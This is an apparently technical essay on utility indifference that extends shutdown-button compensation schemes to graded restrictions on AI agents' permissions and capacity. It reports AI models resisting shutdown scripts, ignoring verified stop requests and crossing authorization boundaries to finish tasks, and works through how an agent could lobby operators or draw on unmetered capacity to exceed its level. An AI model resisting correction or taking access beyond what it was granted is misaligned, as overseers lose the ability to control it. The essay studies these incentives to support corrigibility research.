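# Utility indifference for graded restrictions on an AI system

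## What is utility indifference, and how does it work for one shutdown button?

Utility indifference is a method from AI safety research for designing an AI agent that gains nothing by causing or preventing the press of its own shutdown button. The designers give the agent a compensatory reward when the button is pressed, set so that the agent expects the same total reward whether or not the press happens. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed the method in *Utility indifference* (2010). Later authors treat it as one approach to corrigibility, which means that an AI system does not interfere when its makers try to correct it, change its goals or switch it off.

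Most of this work models the agent as maximising expected reward. In *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (2017), Armstrong and Xavier O'Rourke define a *history* as the sequence of what the agent has observed and done so far. A *policy* is a rule that takes a history and returns the next action, or a probability for each possible action. A *reward function* assigns a number to how well things have gone. Armstrong and O'Rourke score a complete history once, at the end, while other authors score every step and add up the scores, often discounting later steps so that they count for less. The *value* of a history is the reward the agent can expect from there onward. In this literature, an agent has a "reason" or "incentive" to do something only in the sense that doing it raises expected reward.

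### Why a reward maximiser has a reason to resist

Arbital's encyclopedia-style entry *Utility indifference* uses the example of an agent that earns its reward by making paperclips. The agent has no separate goal of survival, but it has a model of the world in which it makes no more paperclips once it is switched off, so an action that lowers the chance of shutdown raises its expected reward. Writing a shutdown routine into the agent's code doesn't solve this problem if the agent can edit that code, because the agent will rate deleting the routine as a way to make more paperclips. *ShutdownMod* (2026), which presents a test of how AI agents respond to shutdown requests in the middle of a task, makes the same argument for goals in general. Avoiding shutdown is useful for almost any goal, so agents with very different goals may all have an incentive to avoid it.

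The scope of the argument is disputed. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that an agent may have many goals, and that some of them, such as respect for what people want, could count against staying on. He also finds the experimental evidence thin. In the study he examines most closely, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a shutdown script. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. An instruction to comply cut that to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. A team at Google DeepMind later eliminated the behaviour in three leading models with clearer instructions.

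Thorstad mainly disputes the leap from such results to existential catastrophe. Utility indifference rests on a much smaller claim, which needs only an agent whose expected reward differs depending on whether the button is pressed. Thorstad himself presents a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley that supports this claim. Under six assumptions, including that the agent does not care about button-tampering as such, the agent will reliably act to prevent the press if it prefers what it expects without one, and to cause the press if it prefers what it expects after one.

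### A payment instead of a prohibition

In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) rejected the idea of penalizing the agent for tampering. If an agent has a reason to deceive its programmers and is penalized for whatever they defined as deception, it has a reason to look for methods the definition doesn't cover. Soares and colleagues thought it better to build a system with no reason to look for them.

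Armstrong had already suggested a way to do so in a 2010 note. In his example, a guard keeps a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. Before defecting, a capable AI would take control of the explosives or the guard. Armstrong proposed changing the AI's goals in only one respect, so that it rates its destruction as highly as successful defection. Such an AI might still defect, but it would most likely leave the explosives alone, since seizing them would make its plan more complicated and add ways for it to fail.

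The construction goes as follows. Let X be a chance event with two outcomes, 1 and 0, and wire the detonator so that it almost certainly fires when X = 1. Take all the possible worlds that share one history up to X. Write U(E₁) for the average utility, by the AI's own reckoning, of those in which X = 1, and U(E₀) for the average of those in which X = 0. Where X = 0 the AI keeps its old utility function u. Where X = 1 it uses

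v = u − U(E₁) + U(E₀).

When v is averaged over the worlds with X = 1, the two copies of U(E₁) cancel, leaving U(E₀), which is what the AI expects if X = 0. For example, if the AI expects 3 if the detonator fires and 50 if it does not, the formula adds 47 to every world in which it fires. The AI still ranks those worlds in the same order, because each has gone up by the same amount, but it is now indifferent to the value of X. The designers can do this without understanding u, which was the attraction for Armstrong, whose scenario concerns an AI with motives too complicated for people to follow.

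Armstrong preferred X to be something like a quantum measurement, with a probability that nobody can shift. A button is harder, since a person presses it and an agent can work on that person. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, adapted the idea to an agent whose programmers may replace its goal: it acts purely on the old goal before the change and purely on the new one after, and gains nothing by blocking or encouraging the change. In the same year Soares and colleagues, Armstrong among them, wrote down what a good solution for a shutdown button would have to achieve:

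1. The agent's utility function gives it an incentive to shut down when someone presses the button.
2. It gives the agent no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It gives the agent no incentive to press the button itself or cause the press in some other way.
4. It favours building sub-agents and successors only insofar as they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise the agent pursues its normal goal.

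These have lasted as a yardstick. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), a rival proposal, still measures itself against them.

A fixed reward for shutting down will generally fail to meet the listed conditions. Soares and colleagues proved that the agent will give something up to make the button press less likely if the reward is too low, or more likely if it is too high. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* illustrates this with a casino game. A gambler with even chances of winning $100 or $10 expects $55. If giving up $10 of the larger prize raises her chance of winning it to 75%, she should do so, because she then expects $70. But if a coin decides whether she gets a red box or a blue box, and each holds $100, she has no reason to change the odds. Giving up $10 from the blue box to raise her chance of getting the red one to 75% would reduce her expected winnings from a certain $100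 to $97.50.

So the shutdown reward has to track what the agent would otherwise have earned, which changes as the agent acts. Soares and colleagues wrote the correction for a model with one action before the button and one after it. If the button is pressed, the agent receives its shutdown utility plus an adjustment equal to the normal utility it expected given no press, minus the shutdown utility it expected given a press. They call the added term a bonus, which removes the reason to prevent the press, and the subtracted term a penalty, which removes the reason to cause it.

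Soares and colleagues found that the agent does shut down when the button is pressed, and that until then it behaves exactly like an agent that is sure no press will come. But it fails the fourth requirement, because it will give up no utility to keep its shutdown behaviour working. It also breaks the third requirement, because the words "given no press" let it raise its expected utility by controlling when the button is pressed. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent on heads and nothing on tails. If the agent only watches, it expects 5. If it first builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, "no press" can only mean heads, and its expected utility rises to 10. Soares and colleagues call this managing the news.

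### The general formula

In *Indifference and compensatory rewards* (2017), a short post, Armstrong reduced the whole family of methods to one subtraction. Suppose an agent has reward function R₀ and follows policy π₀, and its operators want to move it to reward function R₁ and policy π₁. They owe it

V(R₀ | π₀) − V(R₁ | π₁),

the value before the change minus the value after it, both by the agent's own estimate. The payment is positive when the change would cost the agent something and negative when the agent would profit from it.

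The formula also covers agents that need no correction. Q-learning is a common training method in which the agent rates each situation as if it will always take the best action from there on. When operators interrupt such an agent and force it to take a different action, the reward function and the ratings stay the same, so both values are equal and the correction is zero.

*Indifference utility functions* defines the payment for two utility functions, u and v, in a way meant to address the news problem. It supposes that a press very occasionally fails to change the agent. The payment is the agent's expected utility under u, given that someone presses the button and the change fails, minus its expected utility under v, given that someone presses the button and the change succeeds. Both expectations assume that the button has been pressed, so neither requires imagining that it hasn't.

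### Holtman's car factory

Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, tested a correction of this kind in a simulation small enough to follow by hand. An agent runs a car factory for 25 time steps, and in each step it can build ten petrol cars or ten electric ones. People prefer petrol cars at first, gradually discover their disadvantages, and then press a button to stop petrol car production. A petrol car earns the agent 2 before the press and −2 after it, while an electric car always earns 1. If the agent does not interfere, people press the button at the end of step 6.

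But the agent can influence when the button is pressed, by building nine petrol cars in a step instead of ten and using the spare capacity to lobby for an earlier or later press. Holtman defines the agent's lobbying power as the number of steps by which one such action moves the press. The agent doesn't learn, but it predicts its world perfectly and always finds the best plan, so its behaviour reflects the incentives in its reward function rather than a gap in training.

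Without a correction, the agent obeys the button by switching to electric cars after the press. Before the press, it lobbies for delay at every lobbying power above zero that Holtman tried, from 0.1 to 5.0. A step spent lobbying still yields nine petrol cars, worth 18, while a step after the press yields ten electric cars, worth 10. With a lobbying power of 1, each lobbying step delays the press by one step, so the agent can keep collecting 18 per step instead of 10. With a power of 5, it needs to lobby in only one step out of five to hold off the press for as long as the factory runs.

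Designers could try to balance the rewards by hand. With lobbying power at 0.6, Holtman raised the reward for an electric car after the press to 2, and the lobbying stopped. At 1.5 the agent lobbied for delay, and at 2.5 it lobbied for an earlier press. But someone has to find the right number before switching the agent on. If people leave it open until the press, the agent can lobby over that choice too. Holtman credits Armstrong's 2015 paper with the solution of having the agent compute the balance itself at the moment of the press.

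Call the reward function before the press R_N and the one after it R_S. Holtman's correction, paid once, right after the press, is

f_c = V(R_N′) − V(R_S).

R_N′ is R_N with a slot for an extra term, which stays empty in the basic version. The agent calculates both values from the state of the world at that moment. V(R_N′) is what the agent would have gone on to earn if R_N′ had stayed in force, and it makes up for the petrol profits lost to the button press. V(R_S) is what the agent can still earn under R_S. Subtracting it keeps those earnings from counting in favour of a press when the agent plans beforehand.

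Holtman does not state the size of the payment, but it can be calculated from his settings. Nineteen steps remain after step 6, and he discounts each step by a factor of 0.9, so a stream of 1 per step is worth about 8.65. Ten petrol cars a step at 2 each make V(R_N′) about 173.0, and ten electric cars a step at 1 each make V(R_S) about 86.5. The payment is the difference, about 86.5. The same arithmetic gives the effect of leaving out either half.

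| Payment at the press | Value with the press | Value if no press ever comes | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5 | 173.0 | Delay the press |
| V(R_N′) only | 259.5 | 173.0 | Hasten the press |
| −V(R_S) only | 0 | 173.0 | Delay the press, more strongly |
| V(R_N′) − V(R_S) | 173.0 | 173.0 | None |

Once the agent has the money, its later actions can't change the amount. Adding the same constant to the value of every option doesn't change their ranking, so the agent builds electric cars, which is what R_S rewards.

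In Holtman's simulation, the corrected agent no longer lobbies. In all the runs he shows, at lobbying powers of 0.2, 0.5, 1.0, 2.0 and 5.0, it builds petrol cars for six steps, lets the button be pressed on schedule, then switches to electric cars. He also proves that, in a broad class of environments, the agent acts as an R_N′-maximiser would before the press and as an R_S-maximiser would from the press onward. The proof assumes, among other things, that nothing corrupts the agent's reward function and that the agent knows both values exactly.

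The 2015 correction did worse in the same factory. Holtman's agent can foresee the press with certainty, which leaves the expectation "given no press" undefined because it is conditioned on an event with probability zero. When he set the undefined values to zero, the agent lobbied for delay. When he dropped the conditions but still computed the values from one step before the press, it lobbied for an earlier press at powers of 1.0 and above. He also rebuilt the gamble with the button-pressing arm, where winning meant double production in one step and losing meant no cars at all. Under the 2015 correction, the agent gambled even with a 30% chance of winning. Under f_c, it refused at 30% and 40%, was indifferent at 50% and accepted any higher chance.

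It did, however, accept those better odds with the arm attached, because building the arm took no resources and the press that followed a loss made no difference to it. An indifferent agent has no reason of its own to touch the button or to leave it alone. When Holtman let the agent press or disable the button directly, it did so if this raised that step's production by 1% and refrained if this lowered production by 1%. He concludes that designers must also make tampering take a lot of resources, for example by putting the button behind strong encryption or in a guarded site.

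### From a button to a dial

Operators will often want to restrict a working system without shutting it down. They may want to cut its computing time, take away some of its tools or narrow its permissions, and later restore part of what they removed. This control works like a dial whose setting is the restriction level, c, which runs from 0 (off) to 1 (everything authorised). The subscript in Holtman's f_c is an unrelated label. Published work covers single buttons and repeated switches among reward functions, but no paper seems to extend the construction to a continuum of capacity levels, so parts of it have to be derived afresh. Holtman's factory example needed one subtraction, made once, for a change in one direction. What should replace that single term when operators can choose any level and change it repeatedly, in either direction?

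## What changes when a restriction leaves the agent running?

When someone presses the shutdown button, an agent built to the 2015 design by Soares and colleagues switches from its normal goal to one that rewards it for shutting down. A partial restriction leaves the normal goal in place but reduces the resources the agent has for pursuing it. If operators halve a paperclip agent's computing time, it still earns its reward by making paperclips, so it still has a reason to seek more computing time, including time the operators didn't mean it to have.

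Operators can restrict a running agent in three ways:

- An *enforced restriction* removes an action or a resource. For example, the operators revoke a password, and the server refuses the agent's requests from then on.
- An *instructed restriction* tells the agent to refrain from something that it could still do.
- An *override* replaces the agent's choices for a time and then hands control back, with all its abilities intact.

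### Overriding an agent for a time

Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), studied overrides of agents that learn by trial and error. In their example, a warehouse robot earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors or 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and someone then has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing. Going out for a box is therefore worth only 0.5 on average, which gives the robot a reason to stay indoors and sort. Its owners only wanted to keep it out of the rain, but their interventions have changed the task it learns. Yudkowsky (2017) writes in *Interruptibility* that when people do interrupt an agent, "it must not learn to avoid future interruptions."

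Orseau and Armstrong's solution is to treat the interruption as part of the agent rather than its environment. When an operator presses the button, a separate *interruption policy* temporarily chooses the agent's actions. They call an agent safely interruptible if, however often this happens, it learns to act as if nobody will ever interrupt it again.

Whether an agent has this property can depend on one detail of how it learns. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard methods that keep a table of estimates, Q(s, a), of how much reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s. After each step, the method moves the latest estimate towards a target:

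- Q-learning: r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)
- Sarsa: r + γ · Q(s′, a_next)

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation and γ is the discount on later rewards. Q-learning uses its estimate for the best action a′ in the new situation, whatever the agent does next. Sarsa uses its estimate for the action the agent takes next, even if an operator forced it. A forced action can therefore lower Sarsa's estimate for the steps leading to it, and over time the agent learns to avoid those steps. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible if it keeps exploring enough, and that Sarsa is not. They repaired Sarsa by having it use an action drawn from its own policy instead of the forced one.

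Q-learning is an *off-policy* method, which means it can learn the value of one way of behaving while the agent follows another. Its estimates therefore don't depend on who picks the agent's actions. Since the override also leaves the reward function unchanged, Armstrong's general formula gives a correction of zero here. According to the overview *All the indifference designs*, safe interruptibility changes the policy and keeps the reward function, while the original indifference proposal changed the utility function and assumed the agent would always maximise it.

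Orseau and Armstrong showed with a small example that an agent behaves quite differently when it plans with the interruptions in mind. The agent gives the reward at each step half the weight of the one before. It can stay where nobody interrupts it and repeat an action worth 0.9 forever, for a total of 1.8. Or it can take actions worth 1 each, for a total of 2, but on this route operators may force it to take an action worth nothing. If they do so at least half the time, the second route is worth no more than 1.75, so the agent's best plan is to stay where nobody can interrupt it and repeat the action worth 0.9.

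### A lasting cut that the agent foresees

After a short override, an agent has all its abilities back, so it does little harm for it to plan as if no further interruption will come. If it makes the same assumption after a lasting cut, it plans with abilities it no longer has. It might start jobs that it lacks the computing time to finish, or count on a tool that the operators have taken away. Designers therefore have to decide whether the agent should take the cut into account, which the published work on interruptions doesn't have to settle. Ignoring the cut makes the agent plan badly, though it then needs no correction. If the agent takes the cut into account, it plans well but expects less reward at the lower level, which gives it a reason to avoid that level.

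Q-learning does not avoid this problem. If the agent can observe its restriction level and the operators have removed some actions, its update target uses the maximum value over the remaining actions. With enough experience, it learns that situations with fewer available actions are worth less. The operators could instead leave the actions in the table and override every attempt to use them, but that amounts to a permanent interruption. Orseau and Armstrong warn that interrupting an agent with certainty in some situations can keep it from ever learning the best policy, so they let the probability of interruption approach 1 only gradually.

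What the agent stands to lose can be measured by its *level value*, V_c(h), which is the reward it can expect from history h onward if its level stays at c for good and it acts as well as it can. An enforced cut can't raise this value if the reward function stays the same, because any plan that works with fewer actions was also available with more. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 for each customer query it resolves. It has ten hours left and resolves ten queries an hour with all its computing time (c = 1) or four an hour with 40% of it (c = 0.4). V_1 is then 100 and V_0.4 is 40. Without a correction, the agent would give up to 60 resolved queries to prevent the cut.

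Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that even before anyone decides to restrict an agent with a settled goal, the standing possibility of human intervention lowers what the agent expects to achieve wherever intervention would hinder that goal. Clark treats this as an incentive and does not predict that any given system will act on it. Orseau and Armstrong set aside interruptions that follow a schedule or come with advance notice, and wrote that these "may require a completely different solution."

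### Why an indifferent agent may still exceed its level

A compensating reward of 60 at the moment of the cut would make the agent in the example indifferent, because it would expect 100 if its level stayed at 1 and 40 plus 60 if its level dropped to 0.4. But the reward only makes the agent indifferent to the change in its recorded level. Suppose that, after the cut, the agent gets the missing computing time from a machine that the operators don't meter. No published work seems to calculate this case, but the arithmetic is short.

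| | Stays within 0.4 | Gets the rest elsewhere | Gain from exceeding the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payment | 40 | 100 | 60 |
| Payment of 60 | 100 | 160 | 60 |

The agent keeps the payment in either case, so the payment doesn't affect the comparison. In general, an agent held at level c that regains full capacity through an unmetered channel gains V_1(h) − V_c(h), with or without a correction. It has a reason to do so whenever the utility it gives up in the process is less than that difference. In Holtman's car factory, a payment that no longer affected later choices was an advantage because it left the agent free to follow its new reward function, but here the agent still has its old reward function.

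If the agent knows about the unmetered machine before the cut, the payment may give it a reason to cause the cut. If the payment is calculated as though the agent will stay within 0.4, the agent expects 100 without a cut, and 160 if it collects the payment and still works at full capacity. If the calculation includes the unmetered machine, the agent loses nothing by the cut, and the payment falls to zero. That removes the reason to cause the cut, but the agent still resolves 60 more queries by exceeding its level than by keeping to it. Thorstad doesn't require agents to avoid causing shutdown requests, since encouraging a shutdown might be desirable when the agent's own actions would lead to catastrophe, but that exception hardly covers an agent that seeks a cut to collect the payment.

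In ordinary software, an agent's actual capacity can differ from the level on record. The code-hosting service GitHub lets administrators attach a *deploy key*, a credential that opens one repository of code. GitHub warns in *Repository roles for organizations* that anyone who has the private key can still use it after the organisation removes them as a member, when they have no access on record. In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) define an agent's *effective authority* as everything it can cause a system to do, directly or through any credential or tool within its reach, but their proposed safeguards don't cover undeclared credentials and channels.

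### A reward function for each level

A shutdown button avoids this problem through the shutdown goal. Once the agent is rewarded for being off, it gains nothing by finding a way to keep running. An instructed restriction similarly needs a reward function R_c for each level c, chosen so that an agent at that level does best by staying within it. R_1 can be the normal reward function, and R_0 is the shutdown goal, so the shutdown button corresponds to the lowest level. An instructed change of level then switches the agent from one reward function to another, a kind of change that published work on indifference already covers. The payment is calculated by comparing what the agent expects under the old level's reward function with what it expects under the new one's.

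The simplest choice of R_c is the normal reward minus a penalty for exceeding the level. In the query example, computing time above the level brings in six extra queries an hour, so the penalty must exceed 6 for each hour of overuse. If the operators' monitoring detects only one such hour in ten, the penalty must exceed 60. The penalty is also open to the objection that Soares and colleagues raised against penalising deception, because it gives the agent a reason to look for kinds of capacity that the definition leaves out, such as another system it can persuade to do the work.

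Designers could instead give credit only for queries that the agent resolves within its allowance. Overuse would then earn nothing, and they would not have to work out how large a penalty should be. But the agent would have no reason to avoid overuse, and someone would still have to determine which results came from permitted computing time.

An enforced restriction can leave the reward function unchanged if the enforcement covers every route to the missing capacity. Where it covers only some routes, the agent needs R_c for the rest. A correction term can't replace R_c, because R_c has to change the order of the agent's options and a correction term leaves that order as it is.

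### Real ladders of permission

GitHub grades access to a repository through five roles. From least to most access, they are Read, Triage, Write, Maintain and Admin, and each includes everything the roles below it allow. Someone with the Read role can view the code, comment and open issues. Triage adds the ability to label issues and close other people's, and Write adds the ability to change the code. Maintain adds control over many of the repository's settings, and only Admin allows someone to delete the repository or decide who else has access.

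This ladder can be turned into restriction levels, with 0 for no access, then 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, but equal steps on the scale needn't matter equally to an agent. A coding agent that drops 0.2 from Admin to Maintain may be unaffected, while the same drop from Write to Triage stops it from submitting any code directly. The numbers give the order of the levels, but how much the agent loses depends on its task and on what it has already done.

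Permissions can also vary in more than one way at a time. Parkinson and colleagues describe a coding assistant whose access token lets it use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository its user can reach. To summarize one repository's open issues, the assistant needs only two tools that can read that repository. The operators could restrict the tools, the repositories or both. Write access to one repository and read access to all of them are both restrictions, but neither set of permissions contains the other.

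Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, measure authority on six scales at once. They give every action a list of six numbers from 0 to 1, which record how far it

- changes files or other data,
- runs code,
- reaches outside its environment,
- reads sensitive data,
- affects a wide area,
- leaves lasting effects.

For each task they also set an *envelope*, the amount on each scale that is enough to do it. They compare the two lists scale by scale, so staying well below the limit on one scale doesn't make up for exceeding it on another.

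With several scales, the levels form a *partial order*, so some pairs of levels have no higher or lower member. Suppose one setting allows 0.8 for changing data and 0.1 for reaching outside, and another allows 0.2 and 0.9. Moving from the first to the second lowers one limit and raises the other, so it is neither a cut nor an expansion. Each setting's level value is still a single number, so the agent can rank the two settings even though they are unranked on the operators' scale. An agent that edits local files will probably expect more reward under the first setting, and one that gathers information from the web will probably expect more under the second. The correction for the same move could therefore be positive for one agent and negative for the other.

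Tu and Tu's training method is also close to a working example of R_c. Their reward adds points for completing the task and gathering enough evidence. It subtracts points for authority beyond the envelope, and subtracts more when the agent attempts something the environment blocks. They note that these penalties can change which policy is best, as they intend. They trained a small language model, Qwen3.5-4B, on 1,500 tasks and tested it on 500 others. The share of runs in which it completed the task without breaking a limit rose from 64.36% to 98.48%, and excess authority fell from 4.56% of runs to 0.79%.

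These figures come from the best of three training runs. On a smaller set of tasks, that run reached 97.63%, while the other two reached about 86%. Tu and Tu recommend using such training in addition to permission checks and *sandboxes*, closed environments that contain an agent's actions. Their envelopes describe what each task needs, and no operator lowers them while the agent is working.

### What tests of current models have found

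Most published tests of how AI models respond to restrictions concern complete shutdown. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* argues that the resistance Schlatter and colleagues observed came from ambiguous instructions in a setting with conflicting goals. Clearer instructions removed the resistance, but the authors thought it plausible that a modified setting would bring it back.

*ShutdownMod* covers a much wider range of situations. It took records of AI agents at work, cut each record at a sampled point, inserted a request to stop and asked a model to respond. It tested seven models with six different requests at ten points in each of 150 tasks or sessions, for a total of 63,000 trials. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from a trusted operator. They failed to comply in 0.8% of trials on software repairs, 3.6% on command-line tasks and 1.4%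 on recorded conversations with software developers. The highest rate was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B on the command-line tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 never exceeded 0.3%.

Being able to check whether a request was genuine made a large difference. When the researchers removed the signature system, Qwen's rate on the command-line tasks rose to 47.5%, and Fable 5's rose from 0% to 23.0%. But in the developer conversations, 60.8% of the refusals, delays and other failures to stop came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. When models gave a reason, it was often that the task came first or that the work was nearly done.

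None of the six requests in *ShutdownMod* asks an agent to keep working under a restriction. The closest is a warning that the agent has used 95% of its *token budget*, a limit on how much text it may process, but this warning includes an order to stop immediately. One model, Kimi K3, took the warning as a reason to apply its fix quickly before the budget ran out. *ShutdownMod* also doesn't test whether an agent would try to prevent people from making the request. Utility indifference is meant to remove the incentive to do this.

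Other tests do involve limits that leave the agent running. In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026), researchers asked agents to check the free disk space on a server. The agents had working access but met a notice denying them entry, which they could ignore. All of them declined to continue when nobody claimed they were authorised. When the instructions said the server's owner had approved the check, the most capable model went ahead, while the coding agent Claude Code gave more weight to the notice and still declined.

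*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) found that agents showed much less restraint when breaking a limit helped with the task. Each of its 648 tasks was meant to have a permitted route to success and a tempting shortcut beyond the agent's authority. Of the 13 models tested, those that completed the most tasks also crossed boundaries most often, in 43% to 61% of runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed the task in 92% of runs and crossed a boundary in 57%. Llama 4 Maverick crossed one in only 3%, but it completed just 27% of its tasks, so it may have crossed few boundaries because it got little done.

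These rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, because Cao and colleagues kept only tasks in which trial runs had already crossed a boundary. Some of the limits were also professional customs that nobody had stated to the agent. Still, the models completed 86% of the analysed tasks at least once without crossing any boundary, so most of the tasks didn't require crossing one. The boundaries stayed fixed throughout, so the study tested instructed limits but not a change in restriction level.

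Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, comes closest to testing a partial restriction imposed during a task. In the experiments, an agent loses the approval it needs for one action but otherwise works as before. Its instructions require authorisation. In 18 tasks with online services, five models mostly went ahead without authorisation when nothing alerted them to the change, even if they had a tool that could have revealed it. A timely notice prevented nearly all such actions by the GPT, Fable and Sonnet models, but fewer by Qwen and Gemma.

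Santos-Grueiro also compared an unprotected system with an enforced restriction. The GPT, Fable and Sonnet models fixed software bugs and then had to publish the result, but by then they had lost their approval to publish to the live system. All twelve unauthorised changes went through without a check on the approval at the moment of publication, and none did with the check. In eleven of the twelve protected cases where the approval had disappeared without notice, the agent then published to a test system, which it had separate permission to use and which the instructions had named as a fallback. The experiments measure what an agent does after it loses an approval, not whether it would act beforehand to keep one.

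## How is the correction term for each level computed?

Published work shows how to calculate the correction term when the agent's reward function changes. The calculation is similar when the agent's capacity changes, but the two values in it have to be defined differently.

### A single change of reward function

Armstrong and O'Rourke proved the basic result for one change at a fixed time. Their example is a robot at a concert venue. Early in the evening it hands out wristbands at the door, which mark people as old enough to drink, and later it serves drinks at the bar. Half the visitors are old enough, and the robot's impression of a visitor's age is right two times in three. At the door, the robot loses 1 point if it asks for ID. It also loses 1 point if a human inspector, who checks one visitor in a hundred, finds that it got a wristband wrong. At the bar, it gains 1 point for serving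 someone with a wristband and loses 1 for serving someone without.

A robot that maximises the sum of these rewards gives everyone a wristband, because each wristband means a customer later. This earns it 0.99 points per visitor, against about 0.50 for giving wristbands only to people who look old enough. To prevent this, Armstrong and O'Rourke have the robot switch from the door reward, R, to the bar reward, R′, and pay it a correction at the switch:

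C = V(R; h) − V(R′; h).

Here h is the history up to the switch. V(R; h) is the most the robot could expect under R, including any penalty it has already received at the door. V(R′; h) is what it expects under R′, given what it will actually do at the bar.

After the switch, C is fixed, so the robot does best by maximising R′. Before the switch, the robot expects V(R′; h) from its work at the bar, but C subtracts the same amount and leaves only V(R; h). It therefore does best at the door by maximising R. With the probabilities in the example, it expects to lose 1/300 of a point per visitor if it goes by its impression and 1/200 if it gives everyone a wristband, so it goes by its impression.

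Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that if the agent deleted C, it would neither gain nor lose expected reward, so it has no reason to keep C. They suggest making the term more stable by subtracting only (1 − ε)V(R′; h), where ε is a small number. The agent then expects V(R; h) + εV(R′; h), so it is no longer exactly indifferent.

### A change at every step

Operators will usually want to adjust an agent more than once, at times not fixed in advance. *Indifference* (Armstrong, 2019) presents a construction for this case, which Armstrong developed with Henrik Åslund. The agent observes a set of on/off switches at every step, and each combination of settings selects a reward function. Four switches have sixteen combinations, enough for the eleven levels from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The construction therefore covers any finite number of levels, provided each level has its own reward function.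 It also covers several agents at once, such as racing cars that could profit from having each other stopped.

Let R_t be the reward function that the switches select at step t, and h_t the history up to that step. The agent maximises the sum of two rewards:

- The *delayed reward* scores the outcome at step t by R_{t−1}, the function in force when the agent chose its action.
- The *corrective reward* is γ[V(R_{t−1}; h_t) − V(R_t; h_t)], where γ is the discount on later rewards.

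The delay matters because the switches can change between an action and its outcome. If the new function scored the outcome, the agent could gain or lose from the change before any correction was due. The factor γ appears because the two values include only rewards from the next step onward. When the reward function stays the same, the corrective reward is zero.

Armstrong shows that this agent always does what is best under the reward function currently in force, and that it expects the same reward as if this function would never change again. He proves this by *backward induction*, which starts at the last step and works back to the first. At the last step there is no future to compensate for, so the agent maximises the function in force. Now suppose the result holds from step t onward. When the agent chooses at step t−1, it expects V(R_t; h_t) from whichever function R_t comes next. The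 correction subtracts V(R_t; h_t) and adds V(R_{t−1}; h_t), so the agent is left with V(R_{t−1}; h_t) and plans as if the old function will stay. The same argument applies to each earlier step.

Holtman (2020), in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, extended his earlier stop-button design in a similar way. Authorised people can upload a new reward function through an input terminal whenever they like. The agent receives two signals from the terminal: i, the latest upload, and p, the upload that was in force one step earlier. Whenever the two differ, the agent receives

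V_p(s) − V_i(s)

on top of its normal reward, where s is the current state of the world. The agent needs both signals because the payment depends on what it has just lost as well as on what it now has.

Holtman proves that the agent always chooses the action that would be best if the latest upload were permanent. He proves this by induction for a finite number of steps, then takes the limit as that number goes to infinity, which works if the rewards are bounded and γ is below 1. If people upload a new function and later restore the old one, the agent has no reason to interfere with either decision.

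### From reward functions to capacity levels

Neither construction covers an enforced cut in capacity. Both compare two reward functions in the same world, but an agent that loses computing time keeps its reward function. The published formulas would therefore give two equal values and a correction of zero, but the customer-service agent from the earlier example loses 60 queries if operators cut its level from 1 to 0.4 with ten hours left. Its correction has to compare two capacities under one reward function. No published paper seems to derive this version, but the existing proofs need only small changes.

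The payment for a move from level c to level c′ at history h is

C(c→c′; h) = V_c(h) − V_c′(h),

where each level value assumes that the level in question will last for good. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Take the history as it stands at the moment of the change.
2. In the agent's model of the world, hold its capacity at c for all future steps, find the best plan and record the expected reward.
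3. Do the same with its capacity held at c′.
4. Pay the agent the difference once, as the level changes.

The level never changes in either imagined future, so neither value contains any correction terms. If they did, the correction term would depend on the agent's plans, which would themselves depend on the correction term. Soares and colleagues avoided the same circularity in their shutdown model by showing that the correction term is already fixed when the agent takes its last action, so it can't affect which action is best.

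To see why the payment works, define the *corrected value* of a history as the reward the agent can expect from there onward, including all future corrections. The claim is that an agent at level c always has a corrected value of V_c(h). This is true when no steps remain, since both numbers are then zero. Suppose it is true with n steps left, and take an agent at level c with one more step to go. It chooses an action, earns a reward r and arrives at a new history h′, where the operators set some level c′. By assumption its prospects there are worth V_c′(h′), so together with the payment it has

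[V_c(h′) − V_c′(h′)] + V_c′(h′) = V_c(h′).

The new level has cancelled out, so the agent chooses the action available at level c with the highest expected value of r + γV_c(h′). It would follow the same rule if its level stayed at c permanently, so the corrected value with n + 1 steps left is also V_c(h).

The same proof works for an instructed restriction, with R_c as the reward function at level c. The reward for each step must then come from the level at which the agent acted, as in Armstrong's delayed reward.

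In the query example, an agent at level c with T hours left can expect to resolve 10cT queries, so the correction for a change from c to c′ is 10T(c − c′). For a cut from 1 to 0.4, the correction is 60 with ten hours left and 18 with three hours left. If operators raise the level from 0.4 to 0.7 with five hours left, the correction is −15, which cancels the 15 extra queries the agent can now expect to resolve.

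The proof doesn't depend on the number of levels, so in principle there can be a continuum of them. The new level c′ can be one of two settings, any number from 0 to 1, or a list of numbers for several resources. The agent also doesn't need to know how likely each level is, because the sum is V_c(h′) for all of them.

The number of values to compute also grows more slowly than the number of possible moves between levels. Eleven levels allow 110 moves but require only eleven values, because each correction is the difference between two of them. For a continuous scale, designers need a rule that gives V_c(h) for any c, and few real tasks will have one as simple as 10cT.

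### Conditions on the result

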